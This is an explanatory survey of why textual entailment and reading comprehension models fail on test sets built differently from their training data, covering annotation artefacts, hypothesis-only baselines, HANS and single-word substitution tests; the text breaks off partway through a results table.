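# Why textual entailment and reading comprehension models fail on test sets built in a different way from their training data

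## The two tasks, their datasets and what it means to change the generating process

Textual entailment, also called recognising textual entailment (RTE) or natural language inference (NLI), is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. The label is entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if the premise makes it false, and neutral if the premise does neither. For example, the premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails the hypothesis "Some men are playing a sport", and all five people who labelled that pair agreed.

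Reading comprehension is the task of answering a question from a given passage, often by selecting a span of its text. For example, a passage about the weather might mention that precipitation falls under gravity, and the answer to the question "What causes precipitation to fall?" would be "gravity". To answer correctly, a reader has to find the right clause and see that "under" introduces a cause here, not a place.

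Models trained on large datasets for these tasks do very well on held-out examples from the same dataset, but often much worse on examples from elsewhere. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes this pattern for entailment, with roughly human accuracy on held-out pairs but a significant decline for the language model BERT on inferences unlike those in its training set.

*Beyond Leaderboards* (Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro, 2020) surveys 69 papers on weaknesses of this sort and treats the two tasks as one subject, because each can be converted into the other. For example, joining the question to its answer gives the hypothesis "Gravity causes precipitation to fall", and the weather passage becomes the premise of an entailment problem. The datasets are also built in the same way, by taking a large body of existing text and paying people online to write something about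 it.

### How crowdworkers made three datasets

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015, *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*) took the premises for the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) from a collection of about 160,000 photo captions. They showed a caption, without the photo, to a worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The worker wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". The box the worker typed a sentence into determined its label, so the three labels were equally common by design.

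About a tenth of the pairs then went to four more workers each, and a label with at least three of the five votes became the official label. The votes were unanimous for 58% of these pairs, and around 2% got no majority. The finished corpus has 570,152 pairs, with 10,000 in the test set, and no caption appears in both training and test data.

Bowman and colleagues also had to decide what counts as a contradiction. The sentences "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" contradict each other if they must describe the same event, but the pair is neutral if they could describe different events. Asking workers for captions of a single photo pushes them towards the same-event reading. Another team could reasonably have chosen the rule that makes such pairs neutral.

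Captions are a narrow kind of text. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) pointed out that SNLI so rarely mentions yesterday, beliefs or what should happen that a model can ignore them. Their Multi-Genre corpus (MultiNLI, or MNLI) keeps the three-sentence method but takes its source text from ten genres, including telephone calls, government reports, travel guides and fiction. They adapted the wording of the instructions to each genre, and 387 workers wrote and checked the 433,000 pairs. The training data covers only five genres, which the "matched" test set also uses, while the "mismatched" test set uses the other five.

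The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) is the reading comprehension counterpart. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, sampled 536 articles from the 10,000 most linked-to in English Wikipedia and cut them into paragraphs. A worker had about four minutes per paragraph to write up to five questions and highlight the shortest span that answered each. Workers were asked to write hard questions in their own words, and the interface disabled copy and paste. Other workers later supplied at least two more answers for every development and test question. Whole articles were assigned at random, 80% to training and 10% each to development and test. This set-up guarantees that the questioner is looking at the answer while writing the question, and writes the question because the paragraph contains an answer.

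Entailment models are scored by accuracy, the share of pairs they label correctly. Models that answer questions by selecting a span of text are scored by exact match and F1. Exact match is the share of answers identical to one of the reference answers, ignoring punctuation and articles. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the model selects "monsoon trough", exact match is zero. Without the article, the reference has four words. Both of the model's words are among them, so precision is 1, and they cover half of the reference, so recall is 0.5. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.67. The scorer takes the best F1 over the reference answers to each question, then averages over questions. Rajpurkar and colleagues scored people's answers against each other in this way and got 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1. The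 scores were below 100% mostly because people disagreed about which inessential words to include.

### Three things that can change

A dataset's generating process is everything that determines its examples: source texts, writers, instructions, filtering, labelling rules. Let x be an input (premise and hypothesis, or passage and question) and y its label or answer. The process then amounts to a joint probability distribution, which Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, factor in the standard way:

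P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x)

The process that generates a dataset determines how often each input appears and how likely each label is for a given input. A test set is in-distribution if the process that produced the training data also produced it, and out-of-distribution if a different process did. Yang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Text Classification*, define out-of-distribution as P_train ≠ P_test. This definition is correct but nearly useless for diagnosing why a model fails. Elangovan, He and colleagues (2023), in *Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization*, object that it is so broad that almost any example qualifies, so calling a test set out-of-distribution explains nothing until someone specifies what changed.

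In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the probability of each label given the input, P(y|x), stays the same. For example, a model might be trained on photo captions and tested on recipes. One test item could have the premise "Whisk the eggs into the cold milk" and the hypothesis "The milk is hot when the eggs go in". Whoever labelled the captions would call this a contradiction by the same standard as before. This is the fairest kind of test because the standard for a correct answer hasn't changed.

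The label proportions, P(y), can change while the kind of sentence found under each label, P(x|y), stays the same. For example, a third of the training pairs might be contradictions but only a tenth of the test pairs, with the other two labels sharing the rest equally. If the word "empty" is twice as common in contradictions as in hypotheses of either other label, a hypothesis containing it is a contradiction 50% of the time in training but only 18% of the time in the test set. A model with nothing else to go on ought to change its guess. This kind of change is fairly easy to correct for. *Shift Happens* (2021) gives the correction by Bayes' theorem when the new proportions are known. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) shows how to estimate them without any test labels, provided that the classifier's confusion matrix is invertible.

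The labelling rule can also change. Suppose the premise is "The shop opens at nine" and the hypothesis is "The shop is closed at half past eight". Workers told to judge as ordinary readers will mark this as entailment. Workers told to accept only strict logical consequence will mark it as neutral, because the shop might have been open all night. A model trained on labels from one rule and tested on labels from the other may score badly even if it has learned its training rule perfectly. Hupkes and colleagues note that when training and test labels contradict each other, it is unclear what good generalisation would be.

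The term "label shift" has different meanings in different papers. Lipton and colleagues use it for a change in the proportions of the labels, while Hupkes and colleagues use it for a change in the rule that maps inputs to labels, which others call concept shift.

Real datasets seldom differ in only one way. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) added over 50,000 unanswerable questions that look answerable to SQuAD. This changed both the inputs and the rule for what counts as correct, since the right response is now sometimes to decline to answer. One strong system that scored 86% F1 on the original dataset scored 66% on the new version.

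### Why a held-out test misses the problem

A random split puts examples from the same process in both the training and test sets. Suppose the workers use "nobody" only when writing contradictions. A model that has learned "nobody means contradiction" and one that infers the label from the sentences' meaning will give the same answer for every test pair containing the word, because the same workers wrote the training and test pairs under the same instructions. SNLI and SQuAD keep each caption or article in only one set, which stops a model from scoring well by memorising particular texts, but the workers' writing habits still appear in every set.

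Elangovan and colleagues studied a related task, deciding whether a biomedical abstract reports that one protein modifies another. They fitted a small decision tree to crude surface features, such as the distance between the two protein names. Its agreement with the true labels (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.54 on the training set and 0.55 on the test set, so the surface patterns were about equally predictive in both. Its agreement with the predictions of a fine-tuned model was higher, at 0.73, which suggests that the model relied on such patterns more than the labels warranted. On the official test set, 62.5% of the model's positive predictions were correct. When experts checked 30 of its confident positive predictions on fresh abstracts, only 6 were correct. Some of that drop could come from true cases being rarer outside the dataset, which is a change in label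 proportions, but the test set score did not predict the drop, whatever its cause.

### The models, and how to read a gap

Researchers have evaluated three generations of models on these test sets. The first, up to about 2018, consists largely of recurrent networks on word embeddings, which are fixed lists of numbers, one per word, learned from a large corpus. A recurrent network processes the words in order and updates an internal state as it goes. Almost everything such a model learns about the task comes from the task's own dataset. ESIM, a strong example, also compares the words of the premise with those of the hypothesis.

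Models such as BERT and RoBERTa first learn to fill in missing words across a huge body of ordinary text. Their developers then fine-tune them, which means training them further on labelled examples of one task. The most recent models, prompted large language models, can skip fine-tuning. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) gave such models a pair of sentences with lettered choices and took the most probable letter as the answer. Accuracy was poor on nearly every entailment dataset without worked examples in the prompt, improved sharply with one, and levelled off at around ten. Researchers still run fine-tuning experiments. *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (2026), for example, trains models on MultiNLI and tests them on SNLI and on HANS, a set of pairs built from templates to catch models that rely on words the two sentences share.

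The gap is the in-distribution score minus the out-of-distribution score, in percentage points. Williams and colleagues trained ESIM on MultiNLI and got 72.3% on the matched test set and 72.1% on the mismatched one, which covers five genres absent from the training data, a gap of 0.2. On SNLI the same model got 60.7%, a gap of 11.6. These figures don't show why the gap is so much larger for SNLI's captions than for fundraising letters or face-to-face conversation.

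A gap also mixes the model's failure with the difficulty of the test. ESIM trained on SNLI scores 86.7% there, so SNLI is an easy test for a model that has seen its like, and on that comparison training on the wrong dataset costs 26 points, not 11.6. Gaps can even be negative. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on each of three datasets, one of them a small set from the older RTE challenges with only two labels, and tested it on the others:

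| Training data | Own test | On SNLI | On MultiNLI | On RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 90.1% | – | 77.9% | 67.5% |
| MultiNLI | 84.8% | 80.4% | – | 76.5% |
| RTE | 75.1% | 82.0% | 77.3% | – |

The model trained on RTE does better on other test data than on RTE itself, partly because the datasets have different label proportions. For comparisons with RTE, neutral and contradiction are merged into "not entailment", so always giving that answer scores about two thirds on SNLI and about half on RTE.

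The drop in a model's accuracy on one outside test set is also a poor predictor of its drop on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models from the OPT and OLMo2 families on 128 examples and tested each on seven other datasets. One OPT model trained on SNLI scored 96.1% on SNLI itself, 86.0% on MultiNLI and 49.7% on the challenge set PAWS, where it did no better than chance. After removing the effect of in-distribution accuracy, they found that scores on two outside tests could rise together for one model and move in opposite directions for another.

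If human readers also score lower on the new test, the test is harder or its labels are wrong, and the model's drop in score is not evidence of a defect in the model. Schlegel and colleagues therefore count data as adversarial only if it lowers the model's score and leaves the human baseline unchanged. That baseline depends on how it is measured. *NewsQA* (2016) reports human F1 on SQuAD as 90.5% by the SQuAD team's method and 80.7% by another, a difference larger than some of the gaps at issue. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 MultiNLI pairs on which a very large model, Llama 3.1 405B, disagreed with the dataset's label, and found that every one was open to interpretation.

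### Background, semantics and the challenge sets

Arora and colleagues wanted to detect unfamiliar inputs so that a system can decline to answer them. They divide the features of a text into background features, which are independent of the label, and semantic features, which vary with it. Going from film reviews to book reviews is a background shift, since "movie" becomes "book" while "best" still signals praise. A semantic shift happens when the semantic features change, as when a flight-booking assistant gets a request for meal vouchers, or a question-answering system gets a question with no answer.

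The better detector depends on whether the shift is background or semantic. One detector flags inputs on which the classifier has low confidence, and the other flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. A detector's score is the chance that it ranks a random unfamiliar example as more suspicious than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 50%. With SNLI as the familiar data and MultiNLI as the unfamiliar, which is a background shift, the language-model detector scored 96.7% and the confidence detector 75.6%. On news categories absent from training, which is a semantic shift, the confidence detector scored 78.9% and the language-model detector 60.2%.

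Challenge sets, which researchers build to test a particular ability or weakness, fit this scheme poorly. Arora and colleagues classed HANS as a background shift, and the language model did detect its odd templates (98.3%), while classifier confidence was close to guessing (55.0%). Another test, also nominally a background shift, adds "and true is true" to the premise five times. There the language model scored 19.6%, far worse than guessing, because repetition makes text more predictable. Tests that add the phrase only once change the text too little for either detector to be much use.

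The confidence failure is more fundamental because it comes from the definitions of semantic and background features. For example, heavy word overlap between premise and hypothesis goes with entailment in the training data, so it works as a semantic feature for the classifier. But overlap doesn't determine the label in the task as people understand it, so it should be a background feature. A feature like this, which predicts the label only because of how someone made the dataset, is a cue, and it doesn't fit consistently into either category. The factorisation into P(x) and P(y|x) handles cues better. The probability of a label given a cue is the average of P(y|x) over all inputs that contain the cue, weighted by how often each occurs. Changing P(x) can shift that average from mostly entailment to mostly non-entailment without changing the label of any pair. A model that learned the old average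 will then make wrong predictions with high confidence.

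## What models learn from the way a dataset was made

A worker who has to write a false sentence for each of many captions can save effort by writing that the people are sleeping, since that contradicts almost anything else they might be doing. If enough workers do this, "sleeping" appears mostly in contradictions. Training adjusts a model to reduce its errors on the training pairs, so the model can learn to predict contradiction from that word. The rule also works on the held-out test set, because the same workers wrote it. But it gives the wrong answer on a pair from elsewhere in which the premise describes a man napping on a sofa and the hypothesis is "A man is sleeping".

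The easiest part of this account to check is whether the cues exist, because a researcher only has to hide the premise.

### Guessing the label from the hypothesis

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained fastText, an off-the-shelf text classifier, on hypotheses alone. The classifier uses only the words and pairs of adjacent words in a sentence. Whether a hypothesis is entailed depends on the premise, so without one the classifier should do no better than always giving the most common label, which is right for 34.3% of the SNLI test set. It scored 67.0%. On MultiNLI, where the most common label is right about 35% of the time, it scored 53.9% on the matched test set and 52.3% on the mismatched one. The small difference between the MultiNLI scores suggests that the cues come mostly from how workers wrote the hypotheses,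 and only a little from the genre of the source text.

To find the words responsible, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label in the training set:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) p(label)) ]

The numerator is how often the word and the label occur together, and the denominator is how often they would if they were independent. The ratio equals p(label | word) / p(label), so PMI is zero when the word and the label are independent. With three equally common labels, if 88% of the examples containing a word are contradictions, the word's PMI with contradiction is log(0.88 / 0.333), or 0.97 in natural logarithms. The maximum is log 3, about 1.10.

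A word that occurs only five times, always in contradictions, would reach that maximum by luck. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to each word's count under each label. The counts for this word become 105, 100 and 100, and its PMI falls to 0.03. A word that occurs 880 times in contradictions and 60 times under each of the other two labels still scores 0.82.

The top words seem to come from strategies that workers used to write hypotheses quickly. Entailed hypotheses contain "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", which a worker gets by making "dog", "guitar" and "beach" less specific. Neutral ones add a detail that the caption leaves open ("tall", "sad", "favorite") or a reason ("because"). Contradictions contain "nobody", "no", "never", "sleeping" and "cat", the last probably because so many of the photos show dogs. Length is also a cue. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has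 nine tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer.

The instructions given to SNLI's workers may explain some of this. The data is full of animals, outdoor scenes and purpose clauses, and so were the sample answers in the instructions, which were about two dogs. One answer described puppies running "to catch a stick". Gururangan and colleagues think the example primed the workers. That's plausible, but nobody has tested it by collecting a second SNLI with a different example.

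In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) used a recurrent network to run the same kind of test on ten datasets. The scores below are percentages on the test sets, except for MultiNLI, whose scores are from the matched development set.

| Dataset | Where the hypotheses came from | Pairs | Commonest label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
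| SNLI | Workers wrote one for each label | 550,000 | 34.3 | 69.0 |
| MultiNLI | Workers wrote one for each label | 425,000 | 35.5 | 55.5 |
| SPR | Templates about the participants in an event | 150,000 | 65.4 | 86.6 |
| FN+ | The premise with one word replaced | 150,000 | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| JOCI | Text generators; workers judged the pairs | 30,000 | 57.3 | 62.6 |
| SciTail | Science questions and answers; workers judged the pairs | 25,000 | 60.0 | 66.6 |
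| SICK | Rule-based edits; workers judged the pairs | 10,000 | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| MPE | Simplified captions; workers judged the pairs | 10,000 | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| ADD-1 | The premise with an adjective added or removed | 5,000 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| DPR | The premise with a pronoun replaced by a noun | 3,400 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

Poliak and colleagues saw no clear trend by method of construction. Some results do suggest that asking people to write to order creates cues that other methods avoid. SNLI has by far the largest gain over guessing the most common label, at 35 points. Every SNLI hypothesis containing "Nobody" was a contradiction, as were 88% of those containing "sleeping". In MPE, which was also built from photo captions, the most frequent contradiction word on Poliak and colleagues' list was "sitting", and 51% of the hypotheses containing it were contradictions. But SPR has a gain of 21 points,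 slightly more than MultiNLI's, even though no worker wrote SPR's hypotheses. The four datasets with no gain are also the four smallest, and a network with 10,000 examples or fewer may have had too little data to learn cues that were there.

The type of cue also differs between datasets. In FN+, replacing a word often produced an ungrammatical sentence, and such sentences were mostly not entailed. In SPR, the network could use knowledge about the world to predict that "Experts were sentient" is true and "The campaign was sentient" is false. Poliak and colleagues don't consider this strictly wrong, but it means those pairs don't test inference from a premise.

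Other hypothesis-only scores on SNLI range from 61.6% for a small pretrained model (Román Jaimes, 2025, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*) to about 70% for BERT. The problem also occurs outside older entailment datasets. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) cites a small language model, fine-tuned on the answer choices alone, that scored 83% on TruthfulQA-v2, a test of truthfulness, without seeing the questions.

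### Whether models given both sentences use the cues

If a hypothesis-only model predicts labels better than chance, the hypotheses must contain a cue to the label. As *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out, a model that also sees the premise may not rely on that cue, because reading the premise also reduces training error.

Gururangan and colleagues looked for signs that models rely on cues in the hypothesis. They divided each test set into Easy pairs, which fastText classified correctly from the hypothesis alone, and Hard pairs, which it got wrong. They then tested models trained on premises and hypotheses together. ESIM scored 92.6% on the Easy pairs and 71.3% on the Hard pairs in SNLI, and 86.2% and 59.3% in matched MultiNLI.

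Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the models depend heavily on cues. They probably do, but the split is weaker evidence of this than it looks. A pair is in the Hard set because its hypothesis looks typical of another label. Some pairs look that way because the worker made a mistake, and others because the inference is unusual, so a model that ignored cues might also do worse on them. FastText scores zero on the Hard set by construction, so ESIM's 71.3% there means that it had learned a good deal besides fastText's cues.

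A better test is to remove the cue and see whether the prediction changes. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, did this for BERT and RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI. One cue was the word "never", which multiplies the odds of contradiction by 2.86 in that dataset. For each cue, a language model rewrote pairs to remove it while preserving the relation between the sentences, and a second language model checked the result. If the classifier's probability for the label associated with the cue fell reliably, they counted the classifier as using that cue. BERT used nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa used six. Some contradiction cues affected BERT but not RoBERTa, even though both had trained on the same pairs, so a cue found in a dataset may matter for one model and not another. The rewrites often removed several cues at once, which makes it hard to tell which one caused an effect.

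Deleting the Easy pairs from the training data doesn't straightforwardly solve the problem. Gururangan and colleagues give the example of removing every contradiction that contains "no". The word then appears mostly in neutral and entailed pairs, so it becomes a cue for those labels instead. The cue comes from how often the word appears with each label across the whole dataset, even though no individual pair is wrong.

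### Reading comprehension with half the input missing

Reading comprehension has two obvious halves to hide. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, trained models on versions of five datasets with the information in one half destroyed. For the passage-only version they assigned questions at random. For the question-only version of datasets whose answers come from the passage, they replaced the passage with gibberish that had the candidate answers scattered through it. Here are some of the results, as accuracy except for SQuAD, where the score is F1:

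| Dataset | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Books, missing verbs | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |
| Children's Books, missing names | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Who-did-What | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| CNN | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| SQuAD | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

In the Children's Books test, a model reads 20 consecutive sentences from a story and chooses from ten candidates the word missing from the 21st. When the missing word was a verb, the model did better without the story. That makes sense, since "She ___ the door and went in" leaves few options. A program created this weakness by cutting words out of sentences, so it didn't come from workers' habits.

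In Who-did-What, a model has to fill in a person's name missing from the first sentence of a news article, using another article about the same events as the passage. A model that never saw the real question got 52.2% right. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that it had memorised facts about particular people. CNN, which also uses news articles with missing names, replaces the names with anonymous markers, and models given only the question or only the passage score much lower there. The problem was worst on bAbI, a set of 20 artificial tasks generated from templates, where passage-only models got more than half the answers right on 14 tasks.

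SQuAD looks very good, and Kaushik and Lipton call it unusually carefully designed. But the question-only score of 4.0 is weaker evidence than it seems, because selecting the right span from random words is almost impossible, however much the question reveals about the answer. The passage-only score of 14.8 is more informative. It means that a paragraph doesn't reveal which of its phrases someone will ask about, at least to this model.

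### When different people write the test

If the cues are personal habits, a test written by new people should expose them. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tried this with BERT on MultiNLI and two sets of multiple-choice questions written by crowdworkers, OpenBookQA (science) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). A few workers wrote most of the questions in the last two, and one person wrote 24% of OpenBookQA.

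Adding an identifier for the crowd worker who wrote each example raised BERT's accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose by 1.7 points, which is small enough to be chance. BERT could also learn to recognise who had written an example, with F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.91 for the most productive CommonsenseQA workers but below 0.5 for those of MultiNLI.

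Then they held out all the examples written by a group of five workers, trained on the rest and compared the score with that from a random split of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell by between 12 and 23 points for all five groups they tried. On CommonsenseQA, the change ranged from a fall of 9.5 points to a rise of 6.5, but results varied so much between repeats that it's hard to conclude anything from them. On MultiNLI, it ranged from a fall of 4.6 points to a rise of 2.5.

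A group's questions might also just be harder. To separate the two explanations, Geva and colleagues held out one productive worker at a time, then moved between 10% and 30% of that worker's examples into the training set while keeping its size constant. If the examples were inherently difficult, seeing a few of them shouldn't help much. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for every worker tested. On MultiNLI it hardly changed, so Geva and colleagues attributed the differences there mostly to difficulty.

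Models failed on unfamiliar writers in OpenBookQA, but the effect was weak in MultiNLI, the only entailment dataset of the three. This is consistent with the hypothesis-only results. MultiNLI has hundreds of workers following similar instructions, and if most of them use "never" and "nothing" to write contradictions, new workers will too. Testing on new writers therefore doesn't expose a habit that all the workers share. That takes different instructions or test examples that weren't written for the task.

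### Cues that only show when both parts are visible

Many researchers treat a low partial-input score as a certificate that a dataset is clean. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed why it isn't one. They took SNLI pairs and added a meaningless code word to each premise (A, C or E) and another to each hypothesis (B, D or F), chosen so that the combination gave the label:

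| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C in premise | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E in premise | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and column contains each label once, so a model that sees only one of the two code words can't beat chance. If it sees both, it can score 100% by learning which label goes with each of the nine combinations, without understanding any English.

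A dataset like that wouldn't arise by accident, so Feng and colleagues also looked for milder cases in SNLI itself. Their hypothesis-only BERT scored 70.1%, which rose to 74.6% when they also gave it the last noun of the premise. The net gain equals 15% of the pairs it had previously got wrong. For example, adding the word "camera" led it to correctly label "The young boy is crying" as a contradiction. The training data contains several premises in which children smile at cameras, paired with hypotheses in which they cry. A person wouldn't accept "camera" as grounds for a contradiction, though the word is arguably real, if weak, evidence of a smile. A hypothesis-only test can't detect this sort of pattern.

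Poor performance without the premise does not show that a dataset is free of artefacts, but recent benchmark papers still draw that conclusion. *A MISMATCHED Benchmark for Scientific Natural Language Inference* (2025) states that its data has no hypothesis-only artefacts, because models did much worse without the premise. But those models had trained on a different dataset, so they had no opportunity to learn cues peculiar to the new one. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a benchmark about Southeast Asian cultures, makes a similar claim because two large language models scored between 21% and 29% F1 on hypotheses alone, below the 33.3% expected from random guessing. But a model with no premise might sensibly answer "neutral" almost every time, which on balanced data gives an F1 of about 17%, averaged over the labels, whatever cues the hypotheses contain.

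### HANS and the overlap between the sentences

The best-known cue that depends on both sentences is how many words they share. A quick way to write an entailed hypothesis is to delete words from the premise, and Gururangan and colleagues found signs of this in SNLI. The premise contains every word of the hypothesis, in any order, in 8.8% of entailed pairs but only 0.2% of neutral and contradictory ones. Workers hardly ever wrote a false hypothesis by rearranging the premise's words, such as "The man chased the dog" for a premise about a dog chasing a man.

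McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, proposed that models learn three faulty rules from such data:

- Lexical overlap: a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. This fails for "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".
- Subsequence: a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. This fails for "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
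- Constituent: a premise entails any complete phrase or clause within it. This fails for "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

Every constituent is a subsequence, and every subsequence is a case of lexical overlap, so counts of lexical overlap include all three. In MultiNLI's training set, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs with full lexical overlap that are entailed and 261 that are not. The rule that overlap means entailment is therefore right for 89% of these 2,419 pairs. Training does little to discourage this rule, because the exceptions make up only 0.07% of the 392,702 training pairs, and getting them all right would raise training accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Even learning the exceptions may not teach a model syntax. In 133 of the 261, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", and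 a model can handle those by learning a second shortcut about negation.

McCoy and colleagues then built a test, HANS, in which the rule has no such advantage. For each of the three rules, they wrote five templates whose pairs are entailed and five whose pairs are not, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template, 30,000 in all. One of the non-entailed templates pairs "The N1 P the N2 V" with the hypothesis "The N2 V", where N stands for a noun, P for a preposition and V for a verb. For example, it pairs "The managers near the scientist resigned" with "The scientist resigned". They chose words so that every sentence would be plausible, and used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MultiNLI in each construction that the templates need. Because half of the pairs in HANS are entailed, "overlap means entailment" is right 50% of the time there, down from 89%, and is always wrong on the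 non-entailed half.

They trained four models on MultiNLI: BERT, ESIM, a model that ignores word order (DA) and one that receives a parse of each sentence (SPINN). HANS has only two labels, so they counted both neutral and contradiction as "not entailed". On the entailed half every model scored at least 93% for each rule. The other half went like this:

| Model | MultiNLI test set | Overlap, not entailed | Subsequence, not entailed | Constituent, not entailed |
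|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

Averaged over both halves, BERT scores about 55%, a gap of 29 points. The errors are mostly on the non-entailed pairs, where every model in the table scores far below the 50% expected from random guessing.

However, BERT didn't always follow the overlap rule. It got 39% on pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but 0% when the hypothesis swapped subject and object. The 0% came from a single training run. When McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) repeated the training 100 times in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, accuracy on the swaps ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

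HANS is harder than MultiNLI for people too. Crowdworkers averaged 76% on HANS, even after McCoy and colleagues excluded more than half of them for failing simple control questions, compared with 92% on MultiNLI in an earlier study. Three linguists averaged 97% on HANS. But the crowdworkers did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), so general difficulty can't explain why the models fail only on the non-entailed pairs.

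McCoy and colleagues also retrained the models with 30,000 additional pairs made from the same templates as HANS but not included in it. BERT and ESIM then scored close to 100% on every part. DA still scored only 26% on the non-entailed overlap pairs, because it ignores word order and so can't distinguish "The doctor saw the lawyer" from "The lawyer saw the doctor".

To find out whether BERT had just memorised templates, they left some out of the additional data and tested it on those. BERT did well on some of the withheld types, such as sentences beginning with "probably" or "certainly". But on passive premises with entailed hypotheses, such as the premise "The authors were supported by the tourists" with the hypothesis "The tourists supported the authors", its accuracy fell from 100% before the retraining to 0% after. The additional data still contained many passive premises with non-entailed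 hypotheses, and BERT had apparently learned that a passive premise means "not entailed".

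## Entailment tests that change a single word

HANS reuses the premise's words in a different structure. In *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) instead made each hypothesis by replacing one word of the premise. For example, "The man is holding an electric guitar" contradicts the premise "The man is holding a saxophone". Labeling this pair correctly takes hardly any grammar, but it does require knowledge that a saxophone isn't a guitar.

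Older entailment systems looked up facts about word meanings in WordNet, a hand-built database that links English words by relations such as "is the opposite of" and "is a kind of". Neural models did well on SNLI without this lookup. Either they had learned the facts from the training data, or SNLI's test set hardly required them.

### Building the test

Glockner and colleagues took premises from SNLI's training set, so the models had already seen them, and replaced one word in each to make a hypothesis. For entailments, they used a synonym ("sad" becomes "unhappy") or a hypernym, a more general word ("champagne" becomes "wine"). For contradictions, they used an antonym ("sitting" becomes "standing") or a co-hyponym, a different item of the same kind, such as a guitar in place of another instrument. Some replacements also produced a few neutral pairs, such as "wine" becoming "champagne".

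Most of the replacement words came from websites for English learners and were sorted into topics such as colours, drinks and rooms. The countries are close geographically or culturally, such as Japan and China. Every replacement word appears in SNLI's training set, though the number of examples ranges from one for "Portugal" to 248,051 for "man", so a model can't fail just because the word was missing from its training data.

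Automatic replacement sometimes produces nonsense, such as turning "Michael Jordan" into "Michael Syria". Glockner and colleagues therefore discarded a sentence if the new word formed a two-word sequence that occurs fewer than 10 times in Wikipedia. Three crowdworkers then judged whether the two sentences in each remaining pair described the same event, whether the hypothesis added information, and whether it was incorrect or ungrammatical. The researchers removed a pair if any worker answered "yes" to the last question. Otherwise the majority decided the label, which was contradiction if the events differed, neutral if the event was the same but the hypothesis added information, and entailment if it added nothing.

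That left 8,193 pairs. Estimated human accuracy on them is 94.1%, compared with 87.7% on SNLI's test set, so any drop in model scores on the new test isn't because it is harder for people. Some labels are doubtful. *Several Experiments on Investigating Pretraining and Knowledge-Enhanced Models for Natural Language Inference* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2019) cites a premise about a woman surrounded by onions, eggs, tomatoes, beans "and many other things". Changing "tomatoes" to "carrots" gave a pair labelled neutral, but changing it to "pumpkins" gave one labelled a contradiction.

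### The scores

Glockner and colleagues tested three neural models without WordNet. Decomposable Attention (the DA of the HANS results) matches each word in one sentence with similar words in the other. The Residual-Stacked-Encoder turns each sentence into a vector separately and then compares the vectors. The third was ESIM. All three start from GloVe, a widely used set of pretrained word embeddings. Here is their accuracy, along with that of two systems that do use WordNet:

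| Model | Training data | SNLI test | New test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | SNLI | 84.7% | 51.9% | 32.8 |
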